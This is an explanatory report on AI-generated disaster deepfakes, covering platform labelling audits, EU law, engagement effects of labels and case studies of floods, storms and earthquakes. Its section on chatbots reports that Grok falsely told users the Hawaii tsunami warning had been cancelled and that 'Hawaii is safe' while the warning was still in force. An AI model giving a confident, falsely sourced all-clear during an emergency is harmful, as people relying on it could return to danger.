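The most recent of these audits, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), covers Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026, the researchers used new accounts to collect posts for 20 keywords. Fifteen of these, including "disaster", "storm", "explosion", "climate", "war" and "trump", related to risks that large platforms are expected to manage under European law. (The paper's main text also gives "flood" as an example, but the full list of keywords omits it.) The other five, such as "madewithai", referred directly to AI content. After removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several pictures, the researchers were left with 10,722.

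Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. They first decided whether the picture or video was generated or manipulated, answering yes only if they saw clear signs. They then decided whether it was a deepfake, which European law defines as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A realistic fake video of a flooded street could therefore count as a deepfake even if it shows no faces.

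Of the 400 posts from the risk keywords, 43 (11 per cent) were deepfakes. Only 14 of those 43 (33 per cent) carried the platform's AI label. Deepfakes from the AI keywords carried labels more often, perhaps because people who mention AI in a caption are also more willing to disclose its use. Across the sample, deepfakes with a visible view count had a median of 160,000 views. Some of the deepfakes showed invented war footage, and others were short segments hidden inside longer compilations.

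Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested the platforms directly on 21 September. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files. Fifteen of these contained hidden signals that free tools could detect. The researchers uploaded the files and looked for labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI labels visible without opening the description |
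| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | 82% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. Seven of those labels appear to have been only in the description, so viewers would have seen a label on about half of the uploads without opening the description. TikTok lists C2PA credentials as a detection method in its published policy, yet it did not label the two OpenAI files or the Runway picture, all of which had these credentials. YouTube labelled a clip made with Luma that had only a visible watermark, possibly because of a detection system it introduced in May 2026.

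The researchers then downloaded their own posts. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled flood clip from one platform and posts it on another will therefore often upload a file with fewer signals than the original.

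Platforms' rules for creators have gaps too. Instagram requires people to label realistic AI video and audio but not still pictures, and X lets creators add a label but doesn't require one. A creator could therefore post an unlabelled AI picture of a burst dam on either platform without breaking its labelling rules.

The gap between 61 per cent of test uploads and 33 per cent of deepfakes could arise because files lose their marks as they circulate, or because deceptive posters choose tools that add none. The two samples differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure how often files lose their marks.

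The 33 per cent labelling rate is based on only 43 deepfakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. The researchers did not report disaster posts separately. They may also have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs of AI carried a platform's AI label, so either the labels were wrong or the researchers had been fooled. Missed deepfakes would make the 11 per cent too low. Their effect on the labelling rate is harder to predict, because software that reads a mark in a file works the same way however real the picture looks.

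The audit also could not count content that platforms had already taken down. Between January 2025 and September 2026, almost all the moderation decisions that Instagram reported for synthetic media were removals or demotions. Platforms may have removed the worst disaster fakes before the sample was collected, in which case the labelling rate understates what they do about such fakes. The upload test was limited to one account on each platform, one prompt and very few files.

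### Has labelling improved?

Auditors began to measure labelling on a large scale in 2025. That June, Stanusch and colleagues checked the top search results on TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. In a follow-up for AI Forensics, *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) tracked 354 TikTok accounts that post almost only AI content and collected 43,798 posts in a month.

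The online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made test images and videos to five platforms in its first audit. It repeated the audit with more than 200 files in March 2026, as its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

| Audit | Date | What the auditors checked | Share labelled |
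| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanusch and colleagues | June 2025 | AI posts in search results | TikTok 42% and 59% on two dates; Instagram 3 of 13 |
| Stanusch and colleagues | August to September 2025 | Posts by AI accounts | TikTok 45% |
| Indicator | October 2025 | Test uploads | 33% across five platforms |
| Indicator | March 2026 | Test uploads | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about 50%; TikTok about a third; Instagram 14% |
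| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | Deepfakes from risk keywords | 33% across four platforms |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | Test uploads | 61% across four platforms |

Platforms have become better at labelling files uploaded with their marks intact. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 test images in March and 14 of 17 files in September. Several of the September files had C2PA credentials, which Instagram had apparently ignored in the spring. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the auditors used different tools and partly different platforms, but it is too large to be explained by their choice of files alone.

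TikTok has also taken over much of the labelling from creators. In June 2025 creators had added all but one of the labels that Stanusch and colleagues found on the platform, and later that summer TikTok's own label appeared on only 1.38 per cent of the posts from AI accounts. By August 2026 creators accounted for 37 per cent of the AI labels on TikTok. This shift matters because only 10 per cent of creators in the *Agentic AI Accounts* study labelled their AI content consistently, and about 30 per cent never did.

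Progress is less clear for the posts people come across. The 33 per cent figure for deepfakes in August 2026 is lower than the 2025 figures for TikTok, but the 2025 audits counted harmless AI content and accepted a hashtag or caption as disclosure. When Rijsbosch and colleagues counted all the AI-made or computer-rendered posts in their sample, including those found through the AI keywords, 58 per cent had a label or a visible mark in the picture. Label coverage therefore seems to have risen for AI content in general but to have stayed poor for realistic fakes on risky subjects.

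Labels are especially likely to be missing from videos that mix AI-generated and ordinary footage, such as a real flood video with a few AI-generated seconds of a collapsing bridge. In June 2025, creators or TikTok had labelled 53 per cent of videos made entirely with AI but only 17 per cent of mixed videos.

### What a missing label tells a reader

Suppose someone searches for "storm" and finds a video with no AI label. In the sample from the risk keywords, 43 of 400 posts were deepfakes, so before looking for a label the chance is about 11 per cent. Taking away the 14 labelled deepfakes leaves 29 deepfakes among 386 posts:

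29 ÷ 386 = 7.5%

This calculation ignores labels on other posts, such as obvious AI cartoons. About 9 per cent of risk-keyword posts in the full collection had an AI label. At that rate, 36 of the 400 posts would be labelled, and 29 of the 364 unlabelled posts, or 8 per cent, would be deepfakes. In both calculations, a missing label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake by only about three percentage points, so it is weak evidence that a camera recorded the scene.

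Even the 8 per cent may be too low. If the experts had overlooked another 20 deepfakes without labels, the chance would be about 13 per cent, which is higher than the figure the reader started with.

A label is more informative than the absence of one. On the same assumptions, 14 of the 36 labelled posts (39 per cent) would be deepfakes, and most of the others would presumably be less realistic AI content.

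Better coverage would make a missing label more informative. If platforms labelled 61 per cent of deepfakes, as they did with the test uploads, the first calculation would give 4.5 per cent. At 90 per cent coverage it would give about 1 per cent, and readers could reasonably take a missing label as a sign that footage is genuine.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with Instagram-style posts in Germany, in which seeing labelled images made people rate unlabelled ones as slightly more authentic. A small shift like this is reasonable when people are judging where an image came from, but it becomes a mistake when they also believe the caption more, as in the implied truth effect.

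Viewers' comments seldom make up for missing labels. Among AI accounts' posts that had comments, only 16.5 per cent had one in the top 50 that mentioned AI or questioned whether the content was real. Such comments were more common on posts where the creator had already disclosed the use of AI.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union divides responsibility between two laws. One of them, the AI Act, covers those who make AI content in its Article 50. Providers, the companies behind the generators, must mark outputs in a form that software can read. Deployers, the people or organisations that use a generator beyond personal purposes, must visibly disclose deepfakes.

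These duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their outputs, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS states in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extension did not cover the disclosure of deepfakes. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark outputs at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

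The marking duty now applies to both old and new generators. All the audits took place before the extension ended, so they cannot show whether the duty has increased labelling.

Much disaster content may escape the AI Act's disclosure duty because personal use is exempt. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, the Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and shares it on social media, although the exemption has limits when the person gains an economic benefit. A teenager who makes a fake flood video for fun may therefore have no duty to disclose it, while someone who regularly earns money from such clips may have one. In *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, the law firm William Fry argues for a narrow reading of the exemption, but notes that people who merely pass on AI content made by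 others are not deployers. The dozens of accounts that republished the before-and-after picture from Nepal would therefore have had no duty under Article 50 for doing so.

Article 50 also covers some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An emergency agency that has an official check a machine-translated evacuation order can therefore send it without an AI label, which could make people less likely to believe a true alert.

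The second law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security and public health. The Act lists "prominent markings" on realistic generated or manipulated content as one way to do this, but does not oblige platforms to use them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no guidance on how to handle wrong labels. A platform might satisfy regulators by labelling every suspicious flood picture, even if this cast doubt on genuine photographs.

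China and California give platforms more specific duties. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden marks in a file's metadata, and platforms must check uploads for those marks. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of widely used generators to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment will also require large platforms to detect provenance data and make it available to users. This requirement would address platforms' failure to read marks, which IPTC describes, but would not help with files that were never marked.

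### Do labels cost creators attention?

Creators have less reason to disclose the use of AI if a label reduces their views, likes or shares. The strongest field evidence that it does comes from an analysis of TikTok activity after the platform introduced its disclosure policy. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) reports this analysis and eight experiments, and concludes that disclosures reduced engagement. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

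The experiments pointed to a weaker bond between viewers and creators, partly because viewers thought the creator had put in less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the result. Disclosures that suggested more effort reduced the loss.

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, reached a similar result in two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. Participants viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels reduced engagement, especially with emotional content.

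Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok in June 2025, but they had only 140 such videos and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Wittenberg and colleagues also found no detectable effect of labels on sharing, but their participants saw isolated posts and had no existing relationship with a creator that a label could weaken.

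These findings suggest conflicting predictions for disaster videos. A label may reduce engagement with a flood video only slightly, because the video often comes from a stranger and there is little bond between viewer and creator for the label to weaken. But disaster videos are highly emotional, and Seeger and colleagues found the largest losses of engagement for emotional content. None of these studies tested disaster posts, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

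Disclosing AI use can also make people trust the discloser less. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A legal duty to disclose would therefore not protect honest creators from losing trust, while someone who posts an invented rescue for money could avoid that loss by not disclosing.

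## Reports from real disasters

News reports and fact-checks record what people post during disasters, who shares it and sometimes what harm it does. The table compares seven cases from July 2025 to September 2026 on these points.

| Disaster | What people saw | Who seemed to be behind it | AI label or visible mark | What exposed it | Recorded harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacific tsunami alerts, July 2025 | A chatbot's answer that Hawaii's warning was over | The chatbot Grok, citing the tsunami warning centre | None needed, since users knew they were asking an AI | The warning was still in force | None |
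| British Columbia wildfires, summer 2025 | Aircraft fighting huge fires | A "digital creator" on Facebook | A disclaimer, added a day later | Wrong terrain and fire size | The head of a firefighting firm reposted fakes |
| Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | Sharks in a pool, a ruined airport, people partying | Residents and newsreaders | Labels on some, watermarks on many | Watermarks and visual flaws | Confusion, not measured |
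| Lancaster earthquake, December 2025 | A badly damaged rail bridge | Unclear | None reported | An inspection of the bridge | 32 train services delayed |
| Venezuelan earthquakes, June 2026 | A half-collapsed hotel, a rescued baby | Unclear | None reported | The hotel's denial, no record of the rescue | False hope, though not clearly from AI |
| Nepal flood, August 2026 | A town before and after the flood | Ordinary social media users | None reported | A hidden watermark, wrong terrain | None measured |
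| Invented US storms, September 2026 | Radar-style maps with warnings | Weather pages | None reported | No dates and no such storm | None |

These cases are not a representative sample. Each came to light because many people saw the content and someone then caught it, so the sample omits fakes that nobody caught and those that reached only one village's WhatsApp group. The cases therefore cannot show how common AI fakes are or how often a particular check works. View counts are also weak evidence that people believed a fake, because they include both viewers who believed a video of sharks in a hotel pool and viewers who laughed at it.

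After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, RAND researcher Aaron Clark-Ginsburg said he did not know whether there was more false information or "if we're just observing it more", according to Governing's *How Emergency Agencies Can Manage a Storm of Misinformation*.

### What the fakes looked like

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica about a month after OpenAI launched a new version of its video generator, Sora. In *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media*, Chan and Sobhan (2025) describe one clip of four sharks in a flooded hotel pool and another of Kingston's airport in ruins. These and other videos drew millions of views. The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica* reports that the news agency AFP found dozens of fakes, including invented newscasts.

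Some of the fakes made the storm look harmless. They showed people, often with strong Jamaican accents, partying, boating and jet skiing. To AFP, the accents seemed intended to reinforce stereotypes, but they may also have made the speakers sound like residents who knew the local weather. PetaPixel's *Wildfire Service Condems AI Images Spreading on Social Media* (2025) reports that the British Columbia wildfire service likewise found images that played down fires as well as images that exaggerated them. People who distrust only spectacular images would miss the fakes that play down a disaster, which could be especially dangerous because they suggest that it is safe to stay.

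The false weather alerts of September 2026 imitated the look of a forecast. Lead Stories found that they followed a template in which only the state and its main cities changed. Each had a colourful map with what looked like a radar image, a list of dangers such as flash flooding and power cuts, and sensible advice such as "Never drive through standing water". One map of Indiana appeared to show a hurricane. The posts never said when the storm would arrive, so they always seemed urgent. Some told readers to check local weather updates, which would have shown that the alerts were false.

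Few of these fakes carried a forged agency name like the BBC logo that Vaccari and colleagues tested. More often, reputable senders passed on fakes by mistake. Greg Witt, who runs a company that fights wildfires, reposted AI images alongside real photographs of his own crews on Vancouver Island. Anyone who checked his account would have found that he was a real expert and that some of his pictures were real.

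News organisations can make the same mistake. After an earthquake killed more than 800 people in Afghanistan in August 2025, *The Times*, the *Daily Express*, MailOnline, the *Mirror* and *The Sun* published pictures that were probably AI-made. They removed the pictures after Full Fact contacted them, according to its article *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*. The outlets were genuine, so neither a verification badge nor a check of the web address would have helped readers. The earthquake was also real, so readers were misled only about the pictures.

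### Labels that did not travel with the content

The people who made these images and videos did not always hide their use of AI. A video that appeared to show Melissa from above was first posted on TikTok with a caption calling it "a simulation made with ai", according to Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI*. Elmas (2025), in *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online*, found that an Australian account had shared an aerial video on Facebook as real. The video had an accurate AI label on TikTok, but this did not help people who saw only the Facebook copy.

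Labels can also arrive too late. In *BC Wildfire Service warns AI photos spread misinformation and uncertainty*, the Canadian Press reporter Nono Shen (2025) describes a dramatic picture that a "digital creator" posted on Facebook on 31 July 2025, with a caption about the Drought Hill fire near Peachland. A note that AI had made the picture for "illustrative purposes only" was added to the caption the next day.

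Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, cites research in which viral posts typically got half their engagement in under two hours. If the remaining engagement halves every two hours, less than 2 per cent is left after 12 hours. Facebook posts may last longer, but most people who saw the picture would still miss a note added the next day.

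Most of the fake Melissa videos that AFP found had a visible Sora watermark, yet many commenters wrote as if the scenes were real. Under a video of an old man refusing to leave his home, one person wrote, "God please protect grandpa's home and mango tree". Some commenters may have been joking, and some accounts may have been automated. But many people in October 2025 had probably never heard of Sora, so they would not have recognized its name as a sign of AI. According to the Miami Herald, other copies had no readable watermark because someone had cropped or blurred it.

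TikTok required creators to label realistic AI content, but AFP found labels on only some of the TikTok videos. TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen videos after AFP reported them. On X, users had added a correction, called a community note, to one version of the shark video, saying that AI had made both the pictures and the voice. Versions on other platforms would not have carried that note.

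### How people exposed them

Hidden watermarks have made some checks very quick. In Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), Sarah Thompson put the before-and-after picture from Nepal through OpenAI's Verify tool, first whole and then each half separately, and the tool found the SynthID watermark each time. The person who posted the picture on Facebook wrote that the flood footage "looks almost unreal" and asked for prayers, but gave no location. An Instagram post placed the scene in Trishuli Bazaar, a town that the flood had hit. The town stands on the inside of a river bend, which does not match the terrain in the picture.

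In August, anyone checking a picture this way had to guess which company's generator had made it, because OpenAI's tool recognised pictures from OpenAI and Google's Gemini recognised pictures from Google. By November, checking was easier because a Google detector could also identify OpenAI's watermark in a picture from Gaza.

A watermark can identify an AI video, but identifying old footage requires a search for earlier copies. Atkinson, in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, examined an AI video of water crashing into a village street, in which a man briefly split into two people and buildings turned into boulders. Google's software found a watermark in it. Two other clips were old footage. One showed a jet bombing a dam, supposedly the cause of the flood, but had been online since May. The other showed an elephant rescuing a man and came from Assam in India.

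Old clips can take much longer to check than AI videos. Elmas traced a Facebook video about Melissa that combined more than a dozen clips, including footage from Mexico, Vietnam, Myanmar and Majorca. A watermark check could have identified an AI-made video in about a minute, but each of these clips needed its own search.

People can also check the claim instead of the picture. After the Venezuelan earthquakes, an image showed a hotel in partial collapse. *Es falsa la imagen que muestra el supuesto derrumbe parcial* (Sanchez Bustamante, 2026) reports that the hotel's representatives denied any damage. In *Es falsa la imagen de un bebé rescatado tras 12 días*, Colos (2026) looked for evidence that rescuers had found a baby alive after 12 days under rubble. Colos found none, and no reliable source had published the picture. Detection tools also classed both pictures as AI-made, but the hotel's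 answer settled whether the building was standing. These checks would have worked just as well if someone had edited the pictures by hand.

A denial is weaker evidence when the person making it has something to lose. A hotel has a commercial reason to say its building is safe, so a photograph from the street or an engineer's inspection would be better evidence than the hotel's own statement.

### Delayed trains and false hope

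The best-documented harm occurred in Lancaster, in north-west England. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the area but caused no reported damage. A picture then appeared online that seemed to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge. The stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

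The railway had good reason to stop the trains even if the picture looked doubtful. Stopping makes sense when

chance of real damage × cost of an accident > cost of stopping

If an accident would cost 10,000 times as much as the delay (an invented figure), the railway should stop trains whenever the chance of real damage is above 0.01 per cent. A crude fake could raise the estimated chance above that threshold as easily as a convincing one. Staff who were better at spotting AI images would therefore prevent few delays, unless they could be almost certain that a picture was fake.

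Faster inspections would help more. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the image like an unconfirmed phone call from the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). He said staff go to the site while others check drivers' reports, CCTV and structural sensors. These checks don't depend on whether the picture looks real or who posted it.

In Venezuela, the harm was emotional. *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela* (Navarro Sorolla, 2026) reports that within days of the earthquakes, people were using AI to invent collapsed buildings and recreate victims. A month after the disaster, false reports of survivors were still raising hopes in the quake zone, according to *Fake news about quake victims gives Venezuelans false hope* (BSS, 2026). It is unclear how many of those reports involved AI, but a false message written by a person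 can hurt a family just as much.

Many AI-made flood and storm videos circulated in China in the summer of 2026. Haberler's *Çin'de sahte AI felaket videoları endişesi* (2026) reports that the videos caused panic, and that officials said people made them to gain followers. Stephen McDonell, the BBC's China correspondent, also found that the videos were causing real problems and that the government had promised a crackdown (*AI or real?*, 2026). However, panic is hard to measure, and a crackdown on false disaster videos could also suppress genuine footage that embarrasses officials.

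Money was a likely motive elsewhere too. Henry Ajder, an AI expert, told Chan and Sobhan that a video with millions of views might earn its creator a few thousand dollars. After the Nepal flood, scams spread alongside the fake images, according to SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026).

In most of the other cases, the harm is plausible but undocumented. The British Columbia wildfire service warned that false images could affect decisions to evacuate, but none of the reports identifies anyone who stayed or left because of one. This may be because few people did, or because nobody asked them.

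### Chatbots as a faulty check

People who doubt a post can ask a chatbot, but chatbots can be wrong about the emergency itself. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for all of Hawaii at 2.43 p.m. and expected waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours, according to Businger (2025).

Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave some users the false answer that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3.23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". The warning lasted until after 10.30 p.m., and the waves did not arrive until the evening. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that four minutes after giving this false answer, Grok correctly answered another user that evacuations were under way. Two people who asked about the warning at almost the same time could therefore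 have reached opposite decisions.

The chatbot's answer had several features that make a message credible. It named the right agency, gave an exact time and gave as its reason that the data showed no significant waves. These details were wrong or misleading, but a reader could have found that out only by going to the agency.

Users also complained about errors in Google's AI summaries of search results. One critic had added "+ai" to the search to bring up a summary, so the example does not show what an ordinary search would have produced. Google replied that its search results update quickly as new information appears.

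The tsunami caused no major damage, and there is no record of anyone hurt because of a chatbot's answer. A false all-clear is still the most dangerous kind of mistake, because someone who believes it may return to the beach. The correct information was already public, so this failure differs from not knowing about a levee that broke ten minutes ago. Today's chatbots are much better than those of July 2025, but users still need to know how recent an answer's information is.

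A chatbot was more useful in Lancaster, where a BBC journalist used one to identify places in the bridge picture that someone might have manipulated, according to GDN Online. Network Rail was sensible to reopen the line only after the inspection, because a fake picture of a bridge does not prove that the bridge is sound.

### Real disasters dismissed as fake

A real photograph taken after flash floods hit Valencia, Spain, in October 2024 showed about 70 vehicles piled up along a street. The photographer had used a telephoto lens from an upper storey, and the picture was unusually sharp. *The images of Spain's floods weren't created by AI* reports that some people responded with "AI image, fake news". People in the picture quizzes also mistook real photographs for AI-generated ones.

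The journalist Charles Arthur checked the photograph by finding the street. In *How AI slop undermines our understanding of reality* (Social Warming), he points to a matching pedestrian-crossing sign and an apartment block from which someone could have taken the picture. The fact-checking site Snopes also judged it authentic on 31 October, according to the database CIMPLE Explorer (2024).

Arthur added that AI could not generate a picture of an existing place, which was a reasonable argument in 2024 but no longer holds. The picture of the Nuwakot house closely resembled the real house, but Siwei Lyu, an expert in digital forensics, told Full Fact that it was "a synthetic re-rendering". A matching street sign is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2024. Several photographs of the same street, taken by people who do not know one another, would be stronger evidence.

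The fake picture of a film crew in Gaza cast doubt on real suffering. UNICEF reported that three children and their pregnant mother died in the November 2026 rains when a sand dune collapsed onto a tent. Driver found that an account based in Israel first posted the picture on 14 November, with an AI label. Two days later, another Facebook post presented it as a reason to distrust the media and added, "It's been verified as genuine and not AI."

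That sentence took little effort to write, and it replaced an accurate label with a false assurance. The picture was inconsistent, because one camera's screen showed a different scene from the one in front of it. But people who already believed that the media exaggerated suffering in Gaza had little reason to look closely at the camera. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's account of defence motivation, in which people choose whatever rule protects their beliefs, would predict this.

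In Valencia, people mistook a real photograph for an AI image, while in Gaza they mistook an AI image for a real photograph. Both mistakes led people to doubt a real disaster. Advice to be more suspicious of pictures might have helped with the Gaza image, but it would have made the reaction to the Valencia photograph worse.

### False rumours before generative AI

People readily spread false rumours about disasters before chatbots existed. Researchers at the University at Buffalo examined more than 20,000 tweets about four false rumours, two from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and two from the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. One of the Sandy rumours was that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded. Insurance Journal's *Beware of Fake Tweets During Disasters* (2018) reports the range of responses across the four rumours.

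| What users did with a false rumour | Share of users who responded |
| --- | --- |
| Retweeted or liked it | 86% to 91% |
| Asked whether it was true | 5% to 9% |
| Expressed doubt | 1% to 9% |

After others had debunked the rumours, fewer than 10 per cent of the users who had spread them deleted their retweets, and fewer than 20 per cent posted a clarification.

These figures cover only people who responded to a rumour, not those who saw one and ignored it, so they do not show that about nine in ten people believed the rumours. If 100,000 people saw a rumour, 1,000 responded and 900 of those spread it, the spreaders would be 90 per cent of those who responded but less than 1 per cent of those who saw it. Jun Zhuang, who led the study, also said that it left out people who may have recognised the rumours as false and moved on.

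The study is still a useful baseline because it shows that people already shared eagerly, expressed little doubt in public and made few corrections before AI could write a fluent post or generate realistic flood imagery. Recycling clips, as happened after Melissa and the Nepal flood, is also an old problem.

AI has mainly lowered the effort needed to make something new. Lucas Hansen, who founded a nonprofit that demonstrates AI fakes, told Governing that having to spend 12 hours learning the skills and 30 minutes making each picture would deter some people. Now they need only seconds. This supports the signalling argument, but it is Hansen's opinion, and he had not measured how many people the effort had deterred.

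### What checking costs residents and agencies

No survey appears to have asked residents of any of these disasters which cues they relied on or how long they spent checking. The nearest evidence comes from researchers and officials. In York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*, Ali Asgary and Maleknaz Nayebi write that people usually check a warning both with official sources or reputable media and with people they know, and that this takes longer when the information is complicated.

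Fakes can reach people through the same friends and relatives they would ask for confirmation. During Hurricane Melissa, Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said she kept seeing videos in her many WhatsApp groups, and that many were fake. If three relatives forward the same clip, it may feel like three confirmations, although none of the relatives has seen the damage. Morris Dixon urged people to listen to official channels, and ministers held a joint briefing to give correct information.

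Rumours take up time that emergency managers need for the disaster itself. In 2024 Deanne Criswell, then head of FEMA, called the false claims after Helene "the worst I have ever seen". Some rescue workers met hostility because of rumours about federal aid. Erica Bornemann, a former head of emergency management in Vermont, told Governing that survivors find it harder to recover if they come to distrust the government and the help it offers. These accounts concern false information in general, and Clark-Ginsburg could not say whether AI images had helped it spread.

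FEMA runs a web page that answers rumours, and Clark-Ginsburg published a 17-point checklist to help officials write social media posts during disasters. The British Columbia wildfire service posted two of the fake images itself and explained that the terrain, fire size and fire behaviour were wrong. This is more useful than a general warning about AI, which also weakened belief in a real video in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment. But correcting images this way requires staff who know the fire well enough to spot the errors, at a time when they have other work to do.

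The wildfire service also advised people to choose trusted sources before an emergency, install its app and sign up for alerts, according to Global News' *BC Wildfire Service warns of sharing AI-generated images of fires* (2025). Finding out which account or app is genuine takes time, and people can do it before a fire starts. The advice works only if the agency posts often enough during the fire, since people who find nothing new in the app will look elsewhere.

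Beaty recommends that agencies announce the end of an emergency as carefully as its start, with signed messages and consistent branding. If people in Hawaii had expected a distinctive all-clear from the warning centre, they would have had reason to doubt Grok's answer when none arrived. Agencies would have to send an all-clear after every emergency, because people who have seen emergencies end without one would learn nothing from its absence.

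Bornemann advises emergency managers to hold regular press conferences. In a large disaster, she says, if they go more than a day without one, someone else is shaping the public account of events.
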